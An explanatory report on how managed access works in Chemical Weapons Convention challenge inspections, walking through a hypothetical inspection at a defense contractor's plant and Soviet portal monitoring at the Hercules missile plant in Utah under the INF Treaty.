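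Under those rules, the host must provide access to the site and then negotiate with the inspectors over how much of each place they see. It must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches, and it may take the measures necessary to protect national security. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, consider the host's suggestions, and leave alone any information that clearly has nothing to do with the treaty. If they pick up irrelevant material, they can't keep it.

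Under managed access, a host gives inspectors some form of access to each place they ask about instead of refusing them entirely. Governments disagree about whether refusal is ever necessary. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told a workshop that a host can provide some access to any building, however sensitive (Tucker, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2002). American officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that access to parts of certain US facilities would be unacceptable, though they would restrict it only as a last resort and would then offer other evidence (*U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1994). The committee thought the treaty effectively let the United States close off much or all of a facility, even without a presidential decision to deny an inspection.

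Delay is hard to tell from managed access because both involve long discussions before inspectors enter an area. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more, so a host that argues over every corridor can use up the inspectors' time without refusing anything. A host acting in good faith has an offer of access ready when the inspectors reach each area.

The treaty allows a host to cover a secret guidance unit with a tarpaulin, but forbids it to use national security as an excuse for hiding a shell full of nerve agent. Most of the difficulty with managed access arises because inspectors cannot tell from the tarpaulin which of these is underneath.

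### The retreat from "any time, any place"

The United States originally wanted something much closer to unlimited inspection. Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva on April 18, 1984, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes its centerpiece as inspections at any time and any place, with no right of refusal. The proposal shocked other governments, which until then had checked arms agreements with satellites and spies. The two superpowers had not yet exchanged even routine on-site inspections.

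The Soviet Union objected that such inspections were unnecessary and too intrusive. In a text on the Marxists Internet Archive, the Soviet government treated the draft as a ploy to rule out further progress in the talks. Some American allies also thought the draft went too far.

The United States changed its position because of objections about protecting its own secrets. Under an unlimited right of inspection, a foreign government could have asked to see a nuclear missile assembly plant or a military command complex, two examples that Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, gives in *Inspections on Request*. The U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection* lists national security, proprietary information, legal problems and conflicts with other treaties as the main grounds for opposing an overly intrusive system. The 1984 offer had probably seemed low-risk while Moscow was likely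 to reject it. Once Soviet diplomats began to accept intrusive inspection, American officials had to consider inspections of their own facilities.

By 1991 the United States had retreated from its earlier position and, with Britain, Japan and Australia, sponsored a new one called "managed access". According to the U.S. Army, a government requesting an inspection would have to specify precisely the suspected violation and its location, and the two sides could then negotiate for up to six and a half days over access inside the site. The final treaty cut this limit to four and a half days.

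Washington still didn't want other countries to be able to block the inspections it requested. When those countries asked for some protection against malicious requests, American negotiators replied that managed access was enough, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was later told. Managed access let the United States keep a strong right to inspect others while limiting what they could learn by inspecting American sites. Even so, in about 1992 a working group told the National Security Council that the government could handle challenge inspections at sites unrelated to chemical weapons only with great difficulty and security costs.

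Much of the practical detail came from Britain, which had held six practice inspections on its own territory by the end of 1990. Most of the measures the treaty now lists already appear in Cooper's article.

### What each measure costs the inspectors

The measures listed in the treaty are examples, so a host can propose others. At an American plant, the government's host team decides which measures to use, and the company can only make recommendations, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that hosts inspections of commercial facilities.

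The simplest measure is to remove sensitive papers from offices. This hinders inspectors more than it seems to, because they use documents to find discrepancies, such as overtime sheets for two shifts at a plant that claims to work one. Inspectors are also not allowed to search people or personal cars leaving the site, so a paper taken off a desk for security reasons could leave the site that day. If the papers are locked in a safe on site, the facility can still show inspectors a page later.

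Shrouding means covering equipment, displays or stores so that inspectors can't see sensitive features. Inspectors can still see the size and rough shape of a covered object, but not its surface detail. In a chemical plant the most valuable secrets are often temperatures, pressures and catalysts, so covering a control panel may be enough. American officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that an inspector could learn little about a secret process from the outside of a reactor vessel. Some chemical engineers disagreed because they thought the plant's layout and the size and shape of the vessels could reveal the process. If they were right, a company would have to cover so much that the inspectors could no longer tell what kind of plant they were in.

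Staff can also log off computers and turn off instruments that display data, so that inspectors see the machinery without knowing what it is doing. The OPCW lost little by this in 2002 because, according to Tucker, it did not recruit experts in forensic computing and could examine a hard disk only as far as its inspectors' skills allowed. Inspectors would lose far more if most of the evidence were electronic.

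A host may also limit what inspectors learn from analyzing samples. The treaty has three lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them. The host may insist that the analysis report only whether a scheduled chemical, or something it breaks down into, is present. Inspectors do this with "blinding" software, which hides part of their instrument's output. Tucker describes five levels of blinding. At the highest, the chemist learns only whether any of the most tightly restricted chemicals was detected, not which one, how good the match was, or whether the instrument was working properly. Changing the level partway through is so awkward that the team would need a second instrument.

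Blinding also hides any new poison that isn't on the schedules. To look for one, the inspectors would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory, which is what a plant with secret ingredients most wants to avoid. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence heard of an experiment in which samples collected outside a rocket propellant plant revealed parts of a classified formula. The government answered that the treaty now let hosts protect such information, but the committee noted that inspectors have an explicit right to take air, soil and water samples at the edge of a site, and it expected some secrets to leak that way. So the hypothetical propellant plant was sensible to limit what the pond test reports, but its planners should also think about soil and drains near the fence. The 2002 workshop considered it a better compromise to let inspectors see the full results with the host's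 chemists beside them. That protects against theft of the data, but the inspectors still see the ingredient.

In exceptional cases, a host may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. For example, one inspector might walk through a pilot plant while the rest of the team waits at the door. The team then has to rely on that person's expertise and observations, and nobody else can confirm what he or she saw. The treaty does not specify who picks the inspector. A host making nuclear components would prefer someone who is not a nuclear scientist, while the team may want to send its specialist in the activity it suspects.

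Cooper adds careful control of conversation, which is not on the treaty's list and which he thought hosts easily overlooked. This measure also has a drawback, because people often tell inspectors more in a casual chat than in a formal interview.

### Random selective access, with numbers

Under random selective access, the host sets the number or percentage of rooms or buildings that inspectors may enter, and the inspectors choose which ones. British officials devised this approach after their early practice inspections went badly. When inspectors had to argue for every bit of access and then found an empty building, they grew more suspicious and demanded more.

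At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors pick 20 percent of the bunkers to inspect. Some of the bunkers they chose contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited while staff masked the sensitive features, and someone checked that nobody going in or out was carrying anything away. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20 percent of them, or about eight. The inspectors never saw enough to work out the building's purpose or how much material it held.

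If only one of the 40 zones had contained chemical weapons, the inspectors would have missed it four times out of five. Cooper therefore overstated the case in arguing that the choice of zones, because nobody could have predicted it, practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. The method works better as a deterrent, because a government has to decide in advance whether to accept a one-in-five risk of exposure.

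The odds of finding a violation improve quickly if it occupies several rooms. Suppose it occupies 10 of a building's 200 rooms, and the inspectors enter 30 at random. The chance that the first room is free of it is 190/200. If so, the chance that the second is too is 189/199, and so on down to 161/171 for the thirtieth. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives about 0.19, so the inspectors have an 81 percent chance of entering at least one of the 10. They would need to enter 51 rooms to reach 95 percent.

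All this assumes that they can choose from the whole building. If the host first withholds 20 rooms as too sensitive, the result depends on which rooms it withholds:

| Rooms the inspectors can choose from | Rooms in violation among them | Chance that 30 random choices include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10 | 81% |
| 180 | 10 | 85% |
| 180 | 5 | 60% |
| 180 | 1 | 17% |
| 180 | 0 | 0% |

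An honest host that withholds 20 innocent rooms slightly helps the inspectors, because they waste fewer choices. A cheating host needs to withhold only the 10 rooms in violation, and can add 10 others to make the list look less suspicious. The inspectors could then enter all 180 remaining rooms and still have no chance of finding the violation.

Inspectors may also enter a room without recognizing what is in it. If shrouds and blank screens hide the violation in half of the offending rooms they enter, the 81 percent falls to about 55 percent.

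Random selection suits places that look alike and have the same purpose, such as a row of bunkers. Tucker describes a misuse of it in an exercise for 28 experts from eight countries. In it, a fictional state under suspicion allowed inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. The five, picked at random by room number, were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area down a hallway and asked to see it, but the hosts refused because it hadn't come up in the draw. If one of the 15 rooms had contained the violation, the inspectors would have had only a one-in-three chance of entering it.

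Several of the experts thought the inspectors should have insisted on walking through the whole laboratory with the doors open before choosing their five rooms. The treaty's wording supports this view because, despite the technique's name, it refers to buildings "of their choice" and doesn't require inspectors to choose without looking first. Inspectors who have seen a locked corridor should be able to use one of their choices on it.

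### The duty to offer other proof

A host that gives less than full access to a place, an activity or some information must make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion by other means. If the host has covered an object, room or vehicle, or kept inspectors out of it, the host must make the same effort to show that it isn't using it for the purpose the accuser alleged.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from its entrance. Cooper adds X-rays, ultrasound and neutron measurements as ways to find out what is inside a munition. In the 200-room example, looking into each of the 20 withheld rooms from the doorway might be more useful than another 30 random visits, because random selection can reach every room except those 20.

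The duty extends only to the suspicion in the inspection request, so a host accused of making nerve agent need not explain a secret radar. A host that makes every reasonable effort to address that suspicion has met the duty, even if the inspectors remain unsure.

No one on site can overrule a host that gives too little access. The experts at the 2002 workshop thought a host could use a managed access technique only if the inspectors agreed to it, but the treaty gives inspectors no power to open a door themselves. In their report, which goes to other member governments, the inspectors must assess how much access and cooperation they got and how far this let them fulfill the inspection mandate, the written instructions on what they were to find out. A contractor that wants one more room closed is therefore asking the United States to accept a worse report, which is one reason the company can't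 make that decision.

### Hard cases

In the British practice inspection of the nuclear components building, the hosts could safely shroud objects because each one was too small to hide anything relevant to chemical weapons. This argument fails for an object the size of the banned item. Suppose inspectors at the propellant plant are looking for shells filled with nerve agent and find a shrouded, classified test motor as long as a shell. An X-ray would show that it isn't a shell, but would also reveal the secret shape of the motor's cavity. An ultrasonic test that shows only whether the filling is solid or liquid would reveal much less, and a solid filling would be good evidence against a liquid nerve agent.

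The solution depends on finding a measurement that distinguishes the banned item from the secret one. Such a measurement may not exist, or the inspectors may not have brought the instrument for it. Size is a poor guide if the accusation concerns research, which could require only a few small bottles.

A worse problem arises when the evidence of compliance is itself secret. Suppose the plant buys tons of a chemical that can be used to make both nerve agent and propellant, and the Navy has classified how it is used in the propellant. Testing for the chemical is pointless because everyone agrees that it is there. The propellant formula, with batch records showing where each ton went, would clear the plant. The plant could instead show the inspectors that it has no equipment for making the agent, but that equipment might be somewhere else. It could also let one inspector check the totals without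 seeing the formula, though the totals might reveal the proportions.

Cooper advised hosts to decide in advance the "irreducible minimum" they must hide, and to prepare fallback offers that reveal progressively more of the secret without exposing that minimum. At a contractor's plant, the Navy would have to set the minimum because the company can't declassify the formula.

The third problem is a room whose existence is classified. Cooper thought a host could not plausibly deny that an entire site existed once another country had asked to inspect it. The host also has to provide a map showing every structure, but the treaty does not clearly require it to list every room inside. If the host quietly leaves the secret room off the list from which inspectors choose, any probabilities they calculate from random selection will be wrong, because they will believe they sampled the whole building.

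The British approach to zones could avoid this problem. Some zones did not match the building's internal divisions, so a secret room could be part of zone 17 without anyone admitting that it was separate. If the inspectors chose zone 17, the hosts could cover what was in it, or divide it again and offer a choice of smaller areas. The inspectors would still have a fair chance of entering the room, but would learn less about the layout. However, the room's owners would have to accept that a foreign inspector might enter it. The Department of the Air Force seems to allow for that, since its security office must protect special access programs from "unnecessary or inadvertent exposure" during inspections, which is a lower standard than preventing all exposure.

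### Can it protect secrets and show compliance?

Supporters of managed access believe that it can do both. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The inspectors' question is narrow, and most of a site's secrets have nothing to do with it.
2. The host can hide those secrets without hiding the answer.
3. An honest host will hide only what it must, and will offer other evidence about whatever it hides.
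4. A host that is breaking the treaty can't offer evidence that is equally convincing.

Inspectors often need a wide view of the plant to answer even a narrow question. They look for anomalies, which they can recognize only if they know what normal work there looks like. The treaty reduces this problem by requiring the accusing country to describe the suspected violation, so the inspectors know roughly where to look. It does less about the observer whom that country may send. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the observer isn't subject to the confidentiality rules that bind the inspectors. The host can restrict where the observer goes or refuse the observer entry, but the inspection report will record a refusal.

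A host can usually protect a secret while still letting inspectors check for a violation if the two differ in some way that a visitor can verify, such as size or the presence of a listed chemical. The classified ingredient in the nerve agent example shows that this isn't always possible. A host also doesn't have complete control over the soil outside its fence. The American government replied in 1994 that some risk would always remain and would depend on how much effort sites put into preparation. That is reasonable, but it means that managed access reduces the loss of secrets without preventing it.

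Honest hosts also hide too much. Participants in Tucker's workshop heard that briefings for inspectors in exercises at American military sites were among the worst, because the hosts tended to make them as uninformative as possible. Excessive secrecy by honest hosts makes it easier for violators to hide, because inspectors can infer less from a closed room when honest hosts often close theirs. As an invented example, suppose that one accused site in 10 is in violation, and that nine violators in 10 keep a certain kind of room closed. If three honest hosts in 10 do the same, a site that keeps the room closed has a 25 percent chance of being in violation. If only one honest host in 20 does, the chance is 67 percent.

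Cooper replied that openness is in an honest host's own interest. Inspectors who get sensible answers early become more considerate about sensitive areas and are likely to leave sooner, which gives them less time to learn things by accident. To give such answers, site staff need to know beforehand what they can safely show, because someone who first hears of the inspection that morning will probably refuse every request.

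The weakest premise of managed access is that a cheating state can't offer evidence as good as an honest state's. In the workshop exercise, the suspected state sent its workers home, supposedly to give the inspectors more freedom. It refused to let them sample some drums that seemed to contain chemical waste, and instead offered them water from the treatment plant, to be analyzed with blinding software. It could present almost every step as cooperation or as a technique listed in the treaty. By the end, the inspectors had seen at least part of every building and found no banned chemicals in their few samples, but they still could not resolve their doubts.

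Tucker therefore rejects the idea that managed access is a panacea and sees few benefits in it for inspectors. That may be too harsh, since many governments would have refused to open their secret sites to inspection without it. But the criticism does mean that inspectors should treat an alternative as an offer they can turn down. In the exercise, they could have asked to sample the drums while the state's own chemists watched the analysis. If the state still refused, water from the treatment plant would have been a poor substitute, because it might never have touched what was in the drums.

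## A Chemical Weapons Convention inspection at a contractor's plant

The time a plant has to prepare these measures depends on the kind of inspection. A company that has declared its chemicals knows that routine inspectors may come, but a challenge inspection can surprise the staff of a site that has never declared anything.

### Routine inspections of declared plants

A plant becomes subject to routine inspection when it handles enough of certain chemicals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the federal rule for private sites, sets the thresholds. The threshold is 100 grams a year for making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, and 200 metric tons for Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry produces in bulk. A plant that makes more than 200 metric tons of unlisted organic chemicals can also be inspected, because its equipment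 might be able to make more dangerous ones.

The State Department normally passes the OPCW's notice to the plant within six hours, and the plant then has four hours to say whether it consents. The plant can also ask the Commerce Department for a free advance team to help it prepare. The team usually arrives a day or two after the OPCW's notice. That is early enough for a Schedule 3 plant, which gets five days' warning, but a Schedule 2 plant gets only 48 hours, so the team might arrive just before the inspectors.

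The plant therefore has to do most of the work beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* advises plants to check the figures in their declarations, have the supporting records at hand, write an opening briefing and identify their sensitive information. Identifying sensitive information matters most to a defense contractor. The host team won't treat business information as confidential unless the plant has pointed it out, and the plant must also identify any technology it knows is under arms export control.

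The visit starts with the briefing and usually a tour by car. Inspectors then follow the declared chemical through the plant, from delivery to waste, and compare what they see with records going back to the start of the previous calendar year. They have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 at a Schedule 3 site. They review their preliminary findings with the host team and plant staff, who can correct mistakes, but they don't give a pass or fail grade.

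Inspectors can ask to see any part of the declared plant site, and the leader of the host team decides whether a request is reasonable. If the declared area is only part of a larger fenced complex, the handbook recommends giving that area its own name. Otherwise, inspectors who expect to see "the Smithville complex" may question why part of it is off limits.

### Who leads, and whether the company can refuse

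eCFR's *Definitions*, the rule that assigns a lead agency to each site, goes by who owns and operates the place. The Defense Department leads at plants it owns, including those that contractors run for it, and the Energy Department does the same for its laboratories and nuclear weapons plants. Every private plant falls to Commerce, with or without defense work.

How much help a contractor can expect depends on who owns the plant, because the military plans mainly for its own property. The Navy has a "Tiger Team" that goes to a Navy site facing a challenge inspection, and a second team that supports the negotiations where the inspectors enter the country (Department of the Navy, 2018). A company that runs a Navy-owned plant can expect help from both teams, but one that owns its plant can't count on either. Navy program managers are still responsible for protecting information about their programs,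 presumably including information at a supplier's plant.

The law that implements the convention, which appears in govinfo's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lets a private company refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". Refusing a routine inspection achieves little, because the government then asks for an administrative warrant. The judge must promptly issue it if an affidavit shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW followed the proper procedure in choosing it.

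For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The accusing country might have only a satellite photograph, or might not want to reveal its source, so a judge could refuse the warrant. The United States would then owe other countries an inspection that its own courts had blocked. The treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches, but it doesn't clearly excuse denying all access.

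Refusal has risks for the company too. A criminal warrant can authorize the seizure of documents and computers, some of which may hold a customer's secrets. Willfully obstructing or delaying a legally authorized inspection is an offense. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors in any case, according to govinfo, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not attend. Congress probably wanted to reassure companies that a treaty inspection would not become a search for other violations.

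### The timetable

The hypothetical propellant plant shows how a challenge inspection would run. The company owns the site and has never declared it, so Commerce leads. Another country alleges that the plant is making a nerve agent in Building 2. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires a three-quarters majority, and neither the accusing country nor the United States can take part in the decision.

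The treaty counts time from the moment the inspectors reach the point of entry, which for these inspections is Washington Dulles International Airport. The timetable depends partly on the perimeter, the line around the area that the inspectors have come to see. These are the latest times allowed, in hours, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security:

| Stage | Declared site, requested perimeter accepted | Undeclared site, different perimeter agreed at the airport | Undeclared site, perimeter disputed |
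|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW notifies the United States | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Inspectors land | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Inspectors reach the site | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Perimeter becomes final | 24 | 36 | 108 |
| Inspection begins inside | 27 | 108 | 108 |
| Inspection ends | 111 | 192 | 192 |

An undeclared plant can have 81 hours longer than a declared one before inspectors enter. A contractor that also runs a declared chemical plant shouldn't plan on having the extra time.

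### Monday and Tuesday: consent and the first traffic log

Suppose the OPCW's notice reaches Washington at 6 a.m. on a Monday, and the inspectors land at 6 p.m. The six-hour target for routine inspections doesn't apply, so the State Department can choose when to tell the plant, and it calls at 8 a.m.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the plant manager has until noon to decide whether to consent. The notice must include the appropriate evidence or reasons the accuser has supplied, so the manager knows what the plant is accused of doing. The manager consents and asks for Commerce's free advance team. Four hours is very little time to find out who at the company has authority to consent, so the site plan should already name that person.

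The company may have had earlier warning, because a government with doubts can first ask for an explanation. If it does, the company has five working days to answer Commerce's written request for information. But the accusing government can skip this step.

Meanwhile, the security officer calls the Navy's program manager and has workers move the spare metal cores off the road. The special access program's security official calls the Air Force. The production manager starts the slowest job in the plan, which is finishing the batch in Building 2, and completes it before the inspectors land.

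At Dulles, the inspectors present their mandate and the perimeter that the accusing country wants. Commerce's host team asks plant staff whether that perimeter fits the actual layout of the site. Someone who knows the roads and drains, who may well not be the manager, has to be available by phone that evening.

By 6 a.m. on Tuesday, hour 12, the host has to start recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter. It can use written logs, photographs or video, or let the inspectors do it. At a plant like this, the host team would probably rely on the guards who already watch the roads. The security officer checks what is in the background of the guards' pictures, because the inspectors will receive them.

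The customers have to decide before then what to do about outgoing shipments. The site plan calls for holding all deliveries. But if trucks usually leave every few hours and the log shows none after Tuesday morning, inspectors may ask why. It might be better to let ordinary commercial trucks keep running.

### Where to draw the line

The accuser draws the requested perimeter. The host can reject it and offer an alternative perimeter by hour 24. The line that results from the talks is the final perimeter.

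Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requested perimeter must run at least 10 meters outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. An alternative perimeter must include the whole requested area, so a host can't use it to exclude a building. It should also stay close to the requested perimeter, normally by meeting two of three tests: it doesn't enclose a much larger area, it runs a short and even distance outside the requested perimeter, and at least part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

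A host may want to enlarge the area under inspection because this moves the band outside the perimeter farther out. Inspectors can work in this band, which is up to 50 meters wide, as soon as they arrive, before they have access to the site itself. They can watch exits, use monitoring instruments and take samples of air, soil and waste water there.

If the accuser draws the line 10 meters outside the walls of Building 2, the band reaches 60 meters from the building. The loading yard for Building 4, where the Navy's motors leave the plant, is 40 meters from Building 2, so inspectors could be standing in it on Wednesday morning. They have to point directional instruments inward, toward Building 2, but they can look in any direction.

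The Navy therefore wants the host team to propose the plant's outer fence as the perimeter, which would put the band in the fields outside. The Air Force is less happy because Building 9 would then be inside the final perimeter, and the host has to provide some access within both the final and requested perimeters. The amount of access is negotiable, but the Air Force could no longer argue that the building is outside the area. The manager worries that the plant's main drain crosses the outer fence at a spot where inspectors could sample it.

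The choice belongs to the host team leader, who hears all three and offers the outer fence on Tuesday afternoon, just before the 6 p.m. deadline. The inspectors object that the fence encloses too much ground. The host still has to bring them to the fence by 6 a.m. on Wednesday, hour 36. There they can use approved location-finding equipment to check that this is the right plant.

The two sides then have another 72 hours to agree. If they don't, the host's perimeter becomes final. This gives the inspectors little leverage, because the host can get the perimeter it wants by waiting. In return, the inspectors can begin work in the band immediately.

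A larger perimeter also makes it harder for the inspectors to track what leaves Building 2. The host's first log covers vehicles leaving the requested perimeter, which here means the roads around Building 2. When the inspectors arrive, they start watching the outer fence instead, so a truck could carry something from Building 2 to another building without passing them. The treaty doesn't clearly require the host to keep the first log going, but the inspectors could ask for that on Wednesday as part of any compromise over the fence.

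### At the gate

From Wednesday morning until the end of the inspection, the inspectors can keep their own record, including photographs and video, of traffic leaving the site. They can go with an escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. They can also inspect departing trucks under managed access, but not anything coming in.

If the host won't show inspectors a load in full, it must offer them other proof of compliance. For example, if a truck is carrying a finished Navy motor, the Navy could hold the truck for a week, which might delay a missile. It could instead let the inspectors measure the crate and look at the paperwork, if neither reveals anything classified. The Navy's program manager has to make that choice, preferably before the truck reaches the gate.

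With the host's agreement, inspectors can use sensors, take samples or pick vehicles at random to search. Random checks suit a plant with heavy traffic because monitoring must not unreasonably delay normal work. If 30 trucks leave in a day and inspectors open six, each truck has a one-in-five chance of being searched. If someone hides evidence in three of the trucks, there is about a 50 percent chance that inspectors will search at least one of those three.

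The samples are harder for the plant to control, because the inspectors can start taking them in the band on Wednesday without anyone's agreement. The host team therefore has until Wednesday, not Saturday, to settle what the analysis will report. Otherwise, the results could reveal the Navy's classified ingredient.

### Saturday: the briefing and the inspection

The host has to let the inspectors in by 6 a.m. on Saturday, hour 108. Before that, the plant's staff brief them for no more than three hours on the layout, the plant's activities, safety rules, practical arrangements, and which staff and records are available.

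The manager is usually the best presenter, because inspectors will ask how the plant works. The security officer checks every slide beforehand. Each customer has to check the parts that relate to its own work, including the site map.

During the briefing the host may say which areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the accusation. This is useful for Building 4, because inspectors will expect a missile motor to be secret. Whether to name Building 9 is a harder decision, because the inspectors would learn that something interesting is inside. Commerce's handbook for routine inspections includes another option, "hide in place", which means planning the route and the presentation to avoid drawing attention to a sensitive area. The Air Force would probably prefer that for Building 9, with a fallback ready in case the inspectors ask about the building.

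The inspectors then write a plan of what they want to see, and the host can propose changes to it at any stage. The 84-hour inspection period runs continuously until 6 p.m. the following Tuesday. The inspectors may split into subgroups, which could leave the plant short of cleared escorts.

Suppose on Sunday a subgroup asks for Building 4's purchasing records to check whether any ingredient for nerve agent went there. The request goes to the host team leader. The manager says the records exist, the security officer says some are classified, and the Navy's representative suggests redacting the classified lines. The leader offers the inspectors the redacted records. If they accept, the host team marks each record with an OPCW confidentiality level and signs it in and out, and the records stay at the plant unless the host agrees otherwise.

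Disagreements within the American side are harder to settle. The Commerce official may think the Navy is hiding so much that the United States will get a bad report, while the Navy may think Commerce is revealing a weapon design just to save time. The public rules don't provide a procedure for settling this at a private plant. The State Department coordinates the treaty with a group that includes the secretaries of defense and commerce, so an argument that the people on site can't resolve would presumably go there. That would use up some of the 84 hours, which is a good reason for the customers to send someone with the authority to decide.

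### The reports

Before leaving, the inspectors may go over their preliminary findings with the host team and the plant. They have 72 hours after returning to their office to submit a preliminary report, which the OPCW sends promptly to the accuser, the United States and the Executive Council.

The United States gets a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can object to any confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, and the OPCW's staff should remove such information where possible, though they make the final decision. The final report goes to the Executive Council within 30 days of the inspection.

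If the draft takes the full 20 days, the Navy and Air Force have at most 10 days to read it and submit comments. The preliminary report is a bigger problem because it reaches the accuser long before this review. While the inspectors are still at the plant, the customers need to raise anything they want kept out of that report.

Commerce sends the final report to the company, which can comment on it. The company also has 90 days to report what the inspection cost it, but the rule has no provision for reimbursement.

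### Whether to use all 108 hours

The Pentagon has good reasons to plan on using all the time the treaty allows, which is five days including the 12 hours' notice. In that time, the military customers can send specialists, agree on a route through the plant and get decisions from the few senior officials who can approve disclosures about a special access program. Workers can finish casting a motor instead of scrapping it. The inspectors might benefit too, since prepared staff tend to refuse less.

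But waiting also reduces testing, because the inspectors are already at the fence and the plant has to stop test firings while they can see or hear them. It loses 30 hours of testing a day across its three stands. If the host lets the inspectors in after a briefing on Wednesday morning, at hour 39, they will be there for 87 hours in all, and the plant will lose about 109 hours of testing. If the host waits until hour 108, they will be there for 156 hours, and the plant will lose 195 hours of testing.

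The treaty also requires the host to provide access "as soon as possible", with 108 hours as the outer limit. Planning for the full period is prudent because the preparations might take that long, but a host that is ready earlier and still waits is not meeting its treaty obligation.

The more serious objection is that a guilty plant could use the five days to get rid of the evidence by burning papers, scrubbing its reactors and driving its stocks away. Defenders of the timetable have two replies to this objection, but neither fully answers it.

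Exit monitoring can miss what leaves the plant. Removing a production line or tons of chemicals takes trucks, and inspectors watch for them from hour 36. But the host need not record any traffic until hour 12, a full day after the notice reaches Washington, and for the next 24 hours the inspectors may depend on the accused government's own log. A government deliberately breaking the treaty would use that first day to move things out. The accuser knows when the request went in, so its satellites might catch the trucks leaving, but a plant can load trucks indoors. Inspectors will not search employees' pockets at any point, so someone could also carry out a memory stick or a small bottle.

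The other reply is that chemical traces persist. Sarin, for example, breaks down into a compound that can remain in soil for years, and even a restricted analysis covers relevant breakdown products. Washing out a reactor also sends residue into the drains, where inspectors may find it from outside the fence. This argument is strong for a plant that has made nerve agent in quantity, but much weaker if the plant has only stored sealed shells, which may have left no residue, or if the violation is research that exists mostly on paper.

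The delay therefore matters mainly when the evidence is something that would fit in a briefcase rather than a contaminated building. An honest host can reduce the problem with little effort by starting the traffic log as soon as the notice arrives and offering the inspectors a continuous recording of the doors of Building 2 from then until they go in. A camera pointed at those doors need not show anything that belongs to the Navy or the Air Force.

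## Soviet and Russian inspectors at American missile plants

Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the exits of a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, around the clock for almost 13 years. In a chemical challenge inspection, inspectors watch a site's exits for several days.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, Hercules Plant No. 1 was the only American defense plant that ever had Soviet inspectors permanently at its exits. The plant was part of a large complex about 15 miles west of Salt Lake City. From 1982 until June 1987, it made motors for the Pershing II, a nuclear missile that the United States based in West Germany. The INF Treaty, signed that December, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

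### Why the inspectors came to Utah

The United States opened the Hercules plant to Soviet inspectors mainly so that it could post its own inspectors at the gates of the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it. American negotiators wanted inspectors there to make sure that no SS-20s came out.

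The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one plant for up to 13 years. The United States had no plant that assembled a permitted missile resembling a banned one, so the Soviet Union got the right to monitor an "agreed" former production plant instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* says the United States designated Hercules, while its companion page on the American preparations says the Soviet Union chose it. Since the treaty required agreement, both governments must have accepted the choice.

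It is less clear how much say the company had. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a review of the INF Treaty by Congress's audit office, concluded that in later agreements affected contractors should have the chance to react to proposals about their property. That suggests some of them had little chance to do so with the INF Treaty.

Hercules also had no control over how long the inspectors would stay in Utah, which depended partly on missile production in the Urals. If, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months in a row without assembling lookalike missiles there, both sides would lose the right to monitor.

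### Fencing off a working plant

The first Soviet planning delegation, which included the head of the Votkinsk plant, came to Magna in February 1988. The inspectors were due in July, so the company and the government had less than five months to get ready.

Hercules still made other rocket motors in the complex. In a talk published as *The INF Treaty*, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who directed the On-Site Inspection Agency, said the United States therefore put a double fence around the part that had made Pershing motors. The nine-foot-high fence was two miles long and enclosed 185 acres. Inspectors could watch that area's exits without gaining any rights over the rest of the complex.

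Builders laid a single portal road out of the enclosure. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave by this road, and smaller vehicles could use two other exits. The Soviet Union had the right to build up to three buildings beside the road, within sight of the plant. American officials gave the Soviet side diagrams of the fence and roads, and photographs of the kinds of vehicles that would come out.

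According to the Federation of American Scientists, every employee and senior manager received training on the treaty and on security precautions. Truck drivers were the most likely to meet an inspector, so training only the security staff would have left gaps.

A week before the inspectors arrived, Lajoie told the local press that the previous five months had been "hectic" and praised Hercules for its "cooperation" after a difficult start. He may have been polite about whatever had gone wrong. Some friction is understandable, since no American plant had done this before and the company had to run a new fence through a working complex while Congress and reporters asked questions.

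The first 22 inspectors landed in Salt Lake City on July 2. They put off starting work until July 5 because of the Independence Day holiday.

### What they could stop, measure and look into

About 400 to 500 vehicles passed in and out of the enclosure each week. The inspectors watched every vehicle that left and patrolled the fence on foot at random times, but they could not enter the plant.

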